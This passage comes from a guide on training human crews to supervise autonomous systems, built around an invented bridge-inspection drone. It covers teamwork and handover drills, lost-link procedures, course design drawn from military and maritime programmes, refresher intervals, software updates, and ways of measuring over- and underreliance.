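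The habit probably helped with the pilot's failures because most of them required people to keep sending it correct information. Equipment failures required something new, such as getting data from a colleague who did not normally supply it, but crews had rehearsed only the normal sequence of messages in training. Johnson and colleagues note that all-human teams have coped better with new conditions after training that disrupted their usual ways of coordinating. A crew should therefore probably practise both when its normal channels work and when they fail.

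The trust results are harder to interpret. Teams with trust-calibration training trusted the pilot about as much at the end as after the first mission, despite the failures in between. The researchers infer that the training had prepared them for failures. But they had no independent measure of how much trust the pilot deserved, and a team whose trust fell after a hijacking may have judged the pilot more accurately. The training was also supposed to lower expectations from the start, yet the groups differed clearly only after the last mission.

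The teams whose trust held up did not cope best. This may be partly because only the machine pilot could steer, so people had to rely on it however little they trusted it. The crew of an inspection drone can take over by hand, so knowing when to trust the drone could matter more to them than it did to the teams in this experiment.

Even the positive results are uncertain. Each group faced at most 30 pilot failures, and chance alone would produce the advantage over control training about once in 40 experiments. The efficiency analysis appears to count every target as separate evidence, although the same 30 teams photographed them all. A team's results are likely to be similar from one target to the next, so the efficiency result is probably less certain than it looks.

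### What a human pilot hides

Researchers call this way of faking a machine the "Wizard of Oz" method. It let Johnson and colleagues give every team the same failures at planned times, which would be hard to do with real software. The set-up was also plausible, because engineers had already built a software agent for the role the confederate played.

Still, a person who follows a script has to decide whether a misspelled or incomplete message counts as an answer, and will often understand what the sender meant when a program might not. The person playing the pilot during practice also had to know which training each team was getting. If the same person played the later missions, small differences in tone or timing could have unintentionally favoured one group.

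A real machine may also make its human teammates communicate less well. In earlier work on the same simulator, a software agent that communicated poorly seemed to make its human colleagues share less information, while a human expert in the same role had the opposite effect. The result therefore shows that a good communicator can help a team, but not that an employer's own system will communicate well.

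Many systems don't converse. The invented drone communicates only through flags, a map and a mode label. Its crew is unlikely to pick up better habits from these, so a person will have to set the example during training.

### Exchanging information on time

The trainer can adapt the coordination training for her crew. Nobody has tested this exercise, or the two that follow, in this form. One crew member flies, which mostly means watching the aircraft, and the other reads the photographs.

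1. The crew list what each of them needs from the other, and by when. The reader needs to hear about a change of route before the drone reaches the next joint. The flyer needs to know which photographs to repeat before the drone leaves that span.
2. On the first simulated flight, the trainer joins them to keep the defect log. She offers each item early, and asks for anything that is 20 seconds late.
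3. On the second flight she stays silent, and the crew keep the log themselves.
4. On the third, the reader's screen stops showing joint numbers. The flyer still has them, so she has to read them out.
5. They listen to a recording together, and mark each piece of information as offered, requested or missing.

The trainer watches whether the crew offer more information and ask for less from one flight to the next. If they go from 12 offers and 12 requests to 24 offers and 8 requests, the ratio of offers to requests rises from 1 to 3. This is an improvement only if the extra messages were useful, because a crew could get the same ratio by reading out numbers that both of them can already see.

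In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation training centre, says that multiple tablets and data feeds already overload helicopter pilots. He wants drones that can manoeuvre around a threat without reporting every sighting to the cockpit. The drone's trainer should ask the crew which messages they didn't need.

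### Handing over authority

In a read-back, the person who receives a message repeats it so that the sender can correct any mistake. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. A read-back suits a handover because both people have to agree on when responsibility passes.

1. Before the flight, the crew write down who may change the route and what would make them take over by hand.
2. Partway through, the trainer calls the flyer away to deal with a question about the road closure.
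3. The flyer tells the reader what she is handing over, which mode the drone is in, what it will do next and what remains unresolved. For example, it is in inspection mode, joint 14 is next, the wind is rising, and two photographs need repeating.
4. The reader checks the screen and then repeats the message, with any differences.
5. The flyer confirms it, and only then does the reader have the aircraft. He says so aloud.
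6. In a later run, the trainer changes the drone's mode while the flyer is still talking, so that her message is out of date by the time she finishes.

The last step matters most, because someone can repeat a sentence perfectly without checking it against anything. The students in Berlin made a similar mistake when they opened all the right readings and still missed the error. The trainer watches where the reader looks before he speaks. She also watches for any time when both people are sending commands or each thinks the other is flying.

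A handover to the drone needs a different check because the drone can't repeat an instruction back. When the flyer returns it to automatic inspection, she waits for the mode label to change, reads the label aloud and watches the first movement. If she takes her hands off the controls as soon as she presses the button, she is assuming that the drone has switched modes.

### Losing the link

When the radio link fails, the crew can't command the drone, even if it is otherwise working perfectly. They depend on its programmed response, so much of the drill takes place before take-off.

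1. The crew say what the drone will do if the link fails in each part of the route, and how long it will take.
2. The trainer cuts the link in the simulator without warning.
3. One person announces the loss, the time and the last known position. The other warns anyone who might be in the drone's path.
4. They watch for the drone to do what they predicted, and agree on a time after which they will treat it as missing.
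5. When the link returns, they check the drone's position and mode before sending any command.
6. In another run, only the flyer's controller fails. The reader's still works, so commands have to go through him.

Johnson and colleagues used a similar partial failure, in which the photographer could no longer message the pilot directly and had to go through the navigator.

The invented drone is set at the factory to climb as soon as it loses the link. In the briefing, the reader points out that it would hit the bridge deck if it lost the link under the bridge. The crew change the setting so that the drone will hover for 30 seconds, fly out on the downstream side, climb and land at its launch point, all within three minutes.

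At 10:14 the trainer cuts the link while the drone is under the third span. The video freezes on a sharp picture of a joint. The flyer pushes the stick forward for eight seconds because she thinks the drone is slow to respond, then announces that the link is lost. The reader radios the road crew to clear the landing area.

The link to the simulated drone returns 80 seconds after the trainer cut it. The drone is in clear air and on its way back. The flyer takes over at once with her stick still forward, and the drone lurches towards a pier.

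In the debrief, the trainer praises the warning to the road crew, then asks how the flyer could have noticed sooner that the picture was frozen, and why she took over when the drone was doing exactly what they had planned. The drone crew decide to watch the clock in the corner of the video and take their hands off the sticks whenever it stops. After the link returns, they will let the drone finish its flight home unless something is in its way.

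On the next run, the drone doesn't come out from under the bridge. The crew had agreed to wait one minute. Without a deadline, they might have kept staring at the tablet. When the minute is up, the reader has the path below closed and goes to look for the drone, while the flyer stays at the controls in case the link returns.

The trainer times the gap between the loss and the first announcement, and notes whether anyone treats the frozen picture as live. If the crew can't say where the drone should be after one minute, they need another briefing before they fly again.

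### Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft

Military pilots are starting to practise directing much larger drones, mostly in simulators so far. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, told a July meeting that operators need to build a basis for trust over time (Defense News, 2026). He considers simulators with people in the cockpits the best tool for this because they allow far more trials than live flying.

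The US Navy has had F-35 pilots use touch-screen tablets to direct several simulated drones against complex threats, as Taylor (2026) reports in *U.S. Navy uses Joint Simulation Environment*. In a statement reprinted in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*, the Navy claims that pilots can fly more missions in the simulator in a week than on outdoor ranges in a year. The statement gives no figures for how well the pilots directed the drones.

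The Air Force has set up an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada to work out how to use its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In July 2026 the unit took YFQ-44A drones to an exercise at Creech Air Force Base. It practised servicing, refuelling, arming and relaunching the drones, and flew them alongside crewed aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

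The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said the aim was to learn by operating outside a traditional test environment (MeriTalk, *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). He compared developing the software to training a student pilot, who learns to hold a position and avoid traffic before moving on to tactics (Autonomy Global, *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*). The same order would make sense for training the people who direct the drones.

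That October, an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A broad instructions in flight, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the simulated combat tasks, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The flight shows that a pilot can direct one drone, but not how much attention this took or how it affected the pilot's own flying.

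In December, two drones of each of the programme's two types flew to Florida for their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote the unit's director of operations, who hoped before the exercise that small steps like this would build "intangibles like trust". He expected these to be as valuable as learning whether the radios and buttons worked.

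Kendall came closest to reporting a result. He said that in simulations, pilots with drones were soundly beating pilots without them and losing no crewed fighters. He gave no data, and even if he is right, the comparison measures the value of having drones. To learn what the training adds, an air force would have to give the same drones and scenario to pilots who had rehearsed together and to others who had not.

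*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on workload. Its 28 participants used simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies, and they did worse with eight drones than with four. The area was also about twice as large with eight, so the extra drones may not be the only reason. The participants plotted routes on a map, whereas fighter pilots are supposed to give broad orders, which should take less attention. But pilots also have to fly their own aircraft, so a simulator trial should measure how well they do that while directing the drones.

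### The word "teammate"

Anania and colleagues defend the idea of teaming with machines. They accept that communication has to change, but expect skills from human teams, such as giving feedback and getting information to the right member at the right time, to improve performance with autonomous systems too. On this view, calling the machine a teammate reminds operators that it needs their input, whereas operators who think of it as equipment may only wait for it to finish.

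The word "teamwork" can also suggest understanding and responsibility that the machine doesn't have. Webb and Hunt, who themselves write about human-robot teams, warn against imagining a rescue robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog. A rescuer who thinks of it that way might expect it to notice that she has fallen and come back for her, when nobody has programmed it to. They also insist that people remain responsible for decisions about values.

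Baker explained what he wants from drones by recalling a scout helicopter crew who knew what he needed without calling him every two seconds. This is useful as a specification because it describes which reports to leave out. But the crew could safely keep quiet because they understood his mission, whereas a drone may be silent only because its software didn't classify something as a threat.

The experiment by Johnson and colleagues supports the case for practising coordination, but it can't settle whether to call the machine a teammate, because every team was told it had a "synthetic teammate". The training that helped did so by changing when people sent messages, and it might have worked just as well if the slides had called the pilot a flight-control program.

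There is some evidence that descriptions matter. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which what people were told beforehand about a chatbot changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they thought it was. That makes the critics' concern plausible, although people are more likely to react this way to a chatbot than to a drone, and thinking a machine is empathetic is not the same as making a mistake in supervising it.

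A direct test would give two groups the same system and the same coordination training, but call the system a teammate in one group and a tool in the other. Researchers could then count the useful messages each group sent and the system errors it caught, and ask its members who was responsible for the errors they missed. Until someone runs this test, trainers can keep the coordination exercises without calling the system a teammate. A drone crew needs to know specifically what the drone will do, such as hover for 30 seconds and then fly home, and "it knows what to do" doesn't tell them that.

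## Building a short course and keeping it current

The trainer for the invented drone now has more exercises than she has time to run. Her employer will release the crew for 14 hours, so she has to decide how to spend each hour. Some existing courses last less than an hour and others last 20 weeks, so she can't tell from them how much time is enough.

### What real courses teach

On 9 February 2026 the US Army began the first pilot of its three-week Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes the course, which is for officers and senior sergeants who will plan operations that involve robots. Students study ground vehicles in the first week, then small drones, the radio spectrum, and the effects of terrain and weather in the second. In the third week they discuss leadership and ethics.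 Each week ends with an exercise in which students plan as commanders of a unit with robots attached. In the first exercise, an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plans.

At the other extreme, a National Guard sergeant learned in under an hour to command a Black Hawk helicopter that can fly itself. During an exercise in Michigan in August 2025, he used a tablet on a Coast Guard boat to run a supply mission from 70 nautical miles away. He then directed the helicopter over Lake Huron while soldiers on board made two parachute drops. These details come from *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), a press release from Lockheed Martin, which makes the helicopter.

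The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out a British civilian scheme for training people to run uncrewed ships from the shore. Trainees must already hold a maritime qualification. They take a course of at least 40 contact hours and stand watch in a control centre for at least 120 hours over 15 days or more. They can then take another 40-hour course for management roles. Instructors must have a time limit and written pass and fail criteria for each practical assessment. The simulator must be able to reproduce a weakening radio link and failures in both the ship and the control centre.

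| Course | Length | Audience | Content | Proof of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army leader course | 3 weeks | Officers and senior sergeants | Capabilities and limits of several kinds of robot, planning, ethics | Three tactical exercises |
| Black Hawk by tablet | Under 1 hour | One sergeant who was not a pilot | Commanding missions from a tablet | He completed the missions |
| British remote ship operator, first level | At least 40 hours, before time on watch | Qualified mariners | Remote navigation, monitoring, emergencies | Assessments with pass or fail criteria |

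The British agency says it may develop formal certification for remote operators if the scheme succeeds, but training companies already offer courses. Glasgow Maritime Academy's *USV Remote Operator ROC Training by The World Yacht* advertises 40 hours of instruction for £9,500, in classes of at most eight, with practice in handling automation or communications failures. The agency has recognised a course in Plymouth under its existing guidance, according to Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026).

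Companies that run driverless vehicles disclose less about their training. Aurora employs remote assistants who advise its driverless trucks but cannot drive them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) lists coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments, but gives no hours or pass rates. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven such companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that no federal standards govern remote assistance and that operators' qualifications vary widely.

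Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although the companies told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. People who only advise a vehicle therefore need training to recognize when their view of the scene may be wrong.

None of these accounts gives evidence that graduates supervise systems better than people who did not take the course. The Army lists what leader-course graduates should understand, and Aurora says it tracks its assistants' performance but gives no figures. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants step in, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate. *Adapting Maritime Education for the Autonomous Era* presents a pilot course that four European institutions ran in 2024–25, and offers its findings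 as a guide for curricula and common standards. Showing that a syllabus changes how operators rely on these systems would require comparing operators who followed it with operators who did not.

The trainer can therefore borrow ideas about structure from real courses, but the evidence for particular exercises still comes from experiments such as those in Berlin.

### Controls and limits

The sergeant's hour with the tablet shows that a well-designed interface can make an aircraft easy to command. A company executive at a 2024 trade show had already directed the same helicopter from 300 miles away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025). Neither demonstration shows whether the operator would have recognised a bad route or a false position.

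Lockheed Martin does not report what the sergeant learned about the helicopter's limits or whether he practised any failures. He may not have needed much of this for a demonstration. Murray reports in *Regular soldier flies remote-control Black Hawk chopper* that a standby pilot was on board for safety, although The Aviationist found it unclear whether safety pilots were in the cockpit. If a pilot was on board, that pilot could supply the knowledge the sergeant lacked. An employer who copied the one-hour course but left out the pilot would be running a riskier operation.

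The crew of the invented drone could also learn in an hour to start an inspection, pause it and bring the drone home. They could do all three perfectly and still make the mistake of pressing "hold" after the drone loses its position. An easy interface may make the problem worse, because new operators can take on difficult jobs before they have learned what makes those jobs difficult.

A designer can write separate objectives for the two kinds of learning. "Start an inspection from the tablet" is about controls. "Refuse to start one when the wind is above the tested speed" is about limits, and an operator can meet the first objective without meeting the second. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Competency Tables* similarly require candidates to explain their responsibility to intervene in automated functions, as well as to operate the equipment.

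### General principles or one product

A course about one product can teach the crew exactly what its "hold" button does, which matters in an emergency, but the button may work differently on the next drone they use. A course on general principles stays current longer and suits people who change equipment often, but it may leave them unsure which button to press.

*Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones* (Snyder, 2025) describes Army plans for small-drone training. All recruits in Fort Benning's initial training would get about 10 hours of virtual practice, and some would then take a one-week operator course with 22 hours of live flying on several systems. They would still have to qualify on the particular drones their unit uses. Similarly, the British ship scheme's general certificate does not replace familiarisation with the company, the control centre and the vessel.

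The inspection crew will use only one drone, so nearly all of their 14 hours of training should be about it. The general part of the course can be a short list of questions to ask about any replacement drone. What does it need to determine its position? How does it show its mode? What does it do when the link fails, and in what conditions was it tested?

### Classroom, simulator or live system

Classroom teaching suits facts that operators can look up, and a simulator suits failures too dangerous to stage with a real drone. Live flying adds wind, glare, tiredness and real consequences.

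The obvious compromise between simulator and live training is to start in the simulator. An Army drone school that opened at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in March 2026 moves soldiers from the classroom to simulators and then to increasingly hard flight tests, according to Army Times' *As the US Army adds drones to formations* (2026).

The British agency also wants simulated exercises to run in real time. Operators stop checking during the quiet parts, which trainers may be tempted to skip to get to the failure. A simulator run in which something happens every 30 seconds would give the crew no practice at staying attentive.

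### Operators alone or with colleagues

Training operators without their managers and technicians is simpler to arrange, and junior staff may find it easier to admit confusion when their manager isn't watching. But a manager who has never seen the drone fail may press the crew to finish in wet weather. A technician who doesn't know how the crew uses the mode label may not warn them that an update has moved it.

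The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* proposes one basic programme for navigators, engineers and system administrators. It covers how to operate an autonomous ship and interpret its performance, along with safety, law and the equipment in the control centre. The programme gives all three groups a common vocabulary before they specialise.

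Specialists should learn the skills that go beyond the shared basics. In October 2026 the Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians, who will program, build and repair autonomous systems and advise commanders on their use. Their course takes 19 weeks. Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reports that the Army made this a separate job to avoid overburdening special forces soldiers. A senior warrant officer said the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a special forces team.

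DVIDS's *Robotics technology Integrators Course* (2026) describes a related Army course for robotics integrators that runs for 20 weeks and has nine modules, including networking and drone design. An operator course should not try to compress all of that. It would be better for the manager and the technician to join the inspection crew for the three hours of teamwork. The manager practises accepting a decision to stop, and the technician learns which changes the crew need to hear about.

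### Fixed hours or a standard

A fixed number of hours is easy to schedule and stops an employer from rushing people through training, but completing those hours is poor evidence of competence. The doctors in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when the advice was flawed.

At Fort Rucker, Alabama, students on a three-week drone course spend 20 to 25 hours in a simulator. The U.S. Army calls this the proficiency threshold and says it came from interviews. Experienced people can probably estimate sensibly how long most students need, but the estimate does not show whether a particular student is proficient.

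Suppose three trainees need 3, 6 and 11 attempts before they can reliably fly the drone clear by hand. A course that gives everyone six attempts wastes half of them on the quickest trainee and sends the slowest to work unprepared. Training each person until they meet a standard avoids both problems, but the employer won't know in advance exactly when the course will finish.

The British ship scheme requires both a minimum number of hours and a pass, which seems right for the drone as well. The 14 hours guarantee that each crew meets a range of conditions, and the pass standard determines whether they may work unsupervised afterwards. The trainer should reserve a half-day for people who need it, or she will be under pressure to pass everybody.

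### The 14-hour course

The trainer divides the time among six parts.

| Part | Hours | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and limits | 2 | Learn the modes, operating limits and six failures, then predict the drone's results on photographs |
| Human limits | 1 | Measure how long they take to respond when distracted, and agree when to swap tasks |
| Simulated runs | 5 | Complete 20 inspections of 15 minutes each |
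| Teamwork | 3 | Practise sharing information, handing over authority and losing the link |
| Testing | 2 | Handle new cases without help |
| Debriefing | 1 | Review their errors and agree written rules for their first real jobs |

Operators spend half of the time on functions and limits doing the photograph exercise from the briefing. In the hour on human limits, each operator guesses how quickly they could take over the aircraft if they were reading a photograph, and the trainer then times them. Guessing two seconds and taking seven gives an operator a better reason to keep watching the aircraft than a slide could.

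Five hours is enough for 20 simulated runs, each with about two minutes of preparation, nine of flying and four of discussion. The drone works normally in 12 of them. Each of the other eight includes a failure. Six of these cover the six failure types, one each, and two repeat a failure in altered form.

The trainer can end four of the normal runs by having the crew fly the drone clear by hand, so each person practises manual flight twice while nothing is wrong. This also keeps the crew from expecting to take over only after a failure.

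The crew's two members do the 20 runs together. If they swap seats after every run, each flies ten and may be flying for only four of the eight failures. For most failure types, one person will therefore have watched the recovery but never performed it.

The trainer should choose the two repeats with this in mind. Lost position leaves little time and requires hand flying, so the second person needs a turn. For the repeat, the two swap places, and the map jumps instead of freezing. She does the same with the unannounced mode change, because either person might be the only one to see it. The crew can work on missed and false defects separately, using photographs, so a second flight is less necessary for these.

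Twelve normal runs are probably too few to restore the crew's trust after eight failures, so the trainer adds many photographs that the drone classified correctly and repeats the real failure rates in the final debriefing. The test will show who is still too suspicious, and those people may need more normal runs before they start work.

She spreads the course over two days, with ten runs each day. Three of the eight failures come on the first day and five on the second. As a small check on memory, she can start the second morning by asking the crew what they would do if the map froze. She will learn more from this than from asking the same question five minutes after the exercise.

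### If the employer allows only one day

Halving every part gives a seven-hour course with two and a half hours of simulation, enough for ten runs. The trainer then has to choose whether to keep the same mix of normal and failed runs or cover every type of failure.

| | 14 hours | One day, same mix | One day, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal runs | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Runs with a failure | 8 | 4 | 6 |
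| Types of failure practised | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Types repeated in altered form | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the same mix, the crew never practise two of the six failures. If the trainer covers all six, the drone fails in more than half of the runs, and the crew have little chance to see what it does well. Either way, the crew never practise the same failure in a second form, so the trainer can't tell whether they recognise the problem or only the scene where they first saw it.

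She could drop the test, which takes an hour of the short course, and use the time for four more runs. That would allow eight normal runs and all six failures, but the employer would have no evidence that anyone could handle the failures alone.

The worst way to shorten the course is to keep the full lesson on controls and cut the material on failures. It may also be the most tempting, because everyone can fly an inspection by lunchtime and the course looks finished.

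If the employer will pay for only one day of training, the crew should do a narrower job. People who have not practised losing position can photograph an open retaining wall, but they shouldn't fly under a bridge without an experienced operator present. They can do more as they complete the missing exercises. Supervision also costs money because it takes the experienced operator's time, and the employer may find that the second day of training would have been cheaper.

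### How quickly people forget

Operators begin to lose what they have learned as soon as they stop using it. In 1998 Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain skills without practice. The loss was small within a day, but after more than a year it averaged about 1.4 standard deviations. A loss of that size would move a typical trainee down to about the 8th percentile of the scores trainees had when the course ended. Skills that depended on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical skills and those that depended on speed.

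In 2014, Casner, Geven and two colleagues found a similar pattern among 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots' hand flying was somewhat rusty but mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better.

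The drone's crew should still practise hand flying, because they will have flown the drone clear by hand only a few times, while airline pilots have practised it for years. But the result suggests that a refresher should make people diagnose a problem as well as work the controls. Beggiato's drivers also forgot the limits they had read about but never encountered, and the crew are likely to forget the rarest failures in the same way.

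Short, frequent practice can slow the loss of skill. In a 2011 experiment by Oermann and colleagues, 606 nursing students had learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Those who practised on a manikin for six minutes a month could still compress the chest deeply enough a year later, while those who did not practise got worse. Resuscitation resembles an emergency takeover because both are rare and must be done immediately, although resuscitation involves more uniform movements and usually a simpler diagnosis.

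None of these studies gives the right retraining interval for someone who supervises a drone. The British ship scheme requires updated training every five years at management level. That may be reasonable for a certificate if operators stand regular watches and take part in drills, but it is much too long between practices of a rare failure. The Army's drone scheme gives units more of the work. Snyder describes master trainers who keep operators proficient and requalify them, and a database that records each soldier's flights and qualifications.

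The inspection crew could do two simulated runs a month, one normal and one with a failure, without knowing which comes first. At 15 minutes a run, this would take six hours a year, and the crew would meet each of the six failures every six months. If they swapped seats halfway through the year, each person would handle each failure as the flyer once a year.

An operator who has not used the drone for three months should repeat the drills for lost position and a lost link before the next job. The three-month interval is a judgement, not a research finding, and the trainer should adjust it. If operators hesitate when they return after two months, the interval is too long. If operators returning after four months still respond quickly and correctly, the trainer can extend it for everyone except the newest operators.

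The runs should come from a larger set than the crew saw on the course. If the crew spends a year watching the map freeze under the same third span, they will get very good at spotting the problem in that one video, but not necessarily in other runs.

### When the software changes

A refresher restores what operators used to know, but a software update may have made some of that knowledge wrong. Courses often change more slowly than software. The British agency requires training providers to review and amend their exam questions every year, but a drone might receive several updates in that time.

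Courses can change faster if their designers plan for it. The U.S. Army's *Forging Overmatch* describes a robotics course that the Army designed to adapt as autonomous systems advance. At Fort Rucker, the officer in charge of the drone course had to build it from scratch in about 90 days. Most system updates require much less than a new course, and if everyone had to retrain after each one, crews would soon start ignoring update announcements.

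After an update and before the next job, the trainer can check each of the six failures and the lost-link drill to see whether the update changes what the crew should notice, what they should do, or when they should rely on the drone. If it does, the crew retrains on that item before using the new version for work that depends on it. If nobody can tell, they treat the new version as untested.

| Update to the invented drone | What changes for the crew | Response |
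|---|---|---|
| Photographs transfer faster | Nothing | Record the version and check it on the old photographs |
| It finds 85 percent of cracks in dry concrete instead of 90 | The figure, but not the choice to rely on it | Tell the crew |
| It finds 60 percent of cracks in dry concrete instead of 90 | They should now search dry photographs by eye | Teach new examples and ask for predictions before the next job |
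| The mode label moves to another corner | The cue for a mode change | Do a simulated run with a gust |
| The lost-link setting returns to the factory climb | The drone would hit the deck from below | Restore the setting and repeat the drill |
| The supplier gives no details | Unknown | Suspend reliance until someone has retested it |

The size of a change in accuracy matters less than whether it changes which decision is right. Of the two changes, only the drop to 60 percent makes the drone worse than the crew, who find 75 percent of cracks by eye. If the crew kept relying on the drone after that drop, they would miss 15 more cracks in every 100.

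An improvement can also reverse what operators should do. Suppose the supplier claims that a new version finds 80 percent of cracks in wet concrete, up from 40. The crew have learned to search photographs of wet concrete by eye, but if the claim is true, they would now do slightly better by leaving those photographs to the drone.

The crew shouldn't change their habits because of a small test, though. If the old photographs include 40 cracks in wet concrete and the new version finds 32 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent, so it may be better or worse than the crew. They should keep searching by eye until a larger test shows which is better, because an unnecessary search wastes an afternoon, while a missed crack could do much more harm. For the same reason, they should need less evidence to resume searching than to stop.

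Several small updates can add up to a large change. If four updates each lower the drone's accuracy on dry concrete by 4 points, it falls from 90 percent to 74. No single drop looks important, but the last version is less accurate than the crew. The trainer should compare each new version with the one the crew trained on rather than with the previous one.

A written notice is probably not enough to change a response that people make under pressure. Suppose an update gives the drone a second way to hold its position, so that pressing "hold" becomes the right response when the satellite signal fails. The crew have spent months learning never to press it in that situation. They can read about the change in ten seconds, but they will need several simulated runs before the new response is their first reaction.

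All this depends on knowing when the system has been updated. One person should be responsible for reading the supplier's notes and recording the version before each job. The employer should postpone automatic updates where the equipment allows it and the delay does not leave a dangerous fault in place. A software agent that runs on a supplier's servers may change without notice. Its operators can give it the same 50 tasks each week and compare the results, although a fixed set will miss changes that affect only other kinds of task.

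## Testing whether trained operators rely on the system appropriately

The 14-hour course for the invented drone sets aside two hours for testing. The trainer could use half an hour for a feedback form, a written quiz and a trust questionnaire. She would then have three scores for each crew member, but she still wouldn't know whether they accept the drone's correct results and reject its incorrect ones.

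### Satisfaction, knowledge and trust

A feedback form measures how much people liked a course, and they may like it because it was easy. The pilots in the Dutch experiment might well have rated the predictable drills higher, even though those drills prepared them less well.

A quiz measures what operators remember when they have time to think. It is worth giving because someone who fails it isn't ready to fly the drone. But a correct answer about the "hold" button doesn't show what an operator will press in an emergency.

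Trust questionnaires seem more relevant, since trust is supposed to guide reliance. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested whether trust and reliance change together. Their online participants judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own, and participants could keep theirs or switch.

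Everyone judged 300 pictures in six blocks. For half the participants, the aid was right 50 percent of the time in the first block and improved by 10 percentage points a block until it was perfect. For the others, it started perfect and declined to 50 percent. Participants rated their trust in the aid after every ten pictures.

Average trust stayed flat in both groups. Holland and colleagues use "dependence" to mean the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Dependence tended to rise as the aid became more reliable and fall as it became less reliable. A trainer who had read only the questionnaires would not have noticed that a perfect aid had become no better than chance.

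But the change in behaviour was modest. Dependence shifted by about 2 or 3 percentage points per block, or perhaps 10 to 15 points in total, while reliability changed by 50. The difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own. The researchers excluded 59 of their 139 recruits, mostly or entirely because those people's first answers were so inaccurate that they probably weren't trying. The participants seem to have had no feedback on whether they were right, which may be why their trust didn't change.

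Other research also finds that trust is a poor guide to reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence, whereas in the experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust ratings hardly changed. The 2024 paper *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites studies in which reported trust and behaviour diverged, but also one that found a strong relationship between them, so the link may depend on the task.

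Questionnaires are still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. However, according to the review, a high or low score cannot establish good judgement. If an operator's trust falls sharply after the course, the trainer has reason to ask why, but not to fail her. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) notes that frequent questions can disrupt the task, so the trainer should ask them between exercises.

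### Four outcomes and two rates

Measuring dependence alone would also not show whether operators rely on the aid appropriately. Holland and colleagues counted every switch to the aid's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. A test of appropriate reliance has to count cases where the aid is right separately from cases where it is wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
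|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| System is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Rejecting a call here means setting it aside and judging the case oneself. When the drone raises no flag, that also counts as a call, of "sound" for the joint. An operator who accepts a wrong "sound" call makes an omission error, and one who accepts a wrong flag makes a commission error.

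The two rates follow from the rows of the table:

- Overreliance rate = wrong calls accepted ÷ all wrong calls
- Underreliance rate = right calls rejected ÷ all right calls

A trainer needs to measure both kinds of error, because an operator can avoid one kind entirely by accepting everything or rejecting everything. She also needs to know the right answer in every test case, so the photographs must come from joints that inspectors have already checked.

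Measuring operators' accuracy separately on cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong can reveal a problem that an average would hide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 difficult questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the AI's two leading answers made them much more accurate on the 46, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76, where they most needed to think for themselves.

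### A course that works and a course that breeds distrust

Suppose a version of the invented drone is right in 90 of 100 cases. When an operator rejects its answer and judges the case herself, she is right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the drone was right. The table shows her results before training, after a good course, and after a course that left her suspicious of the drone.

| | Before training | Good training | Training that breeds distrust |
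|---|---|---|---|
| Right calls accepted (of 90) | 88 | 81 | 60 |
| Wrong calls accepted (of 10) | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Underreliance rate | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 30% | 20% |
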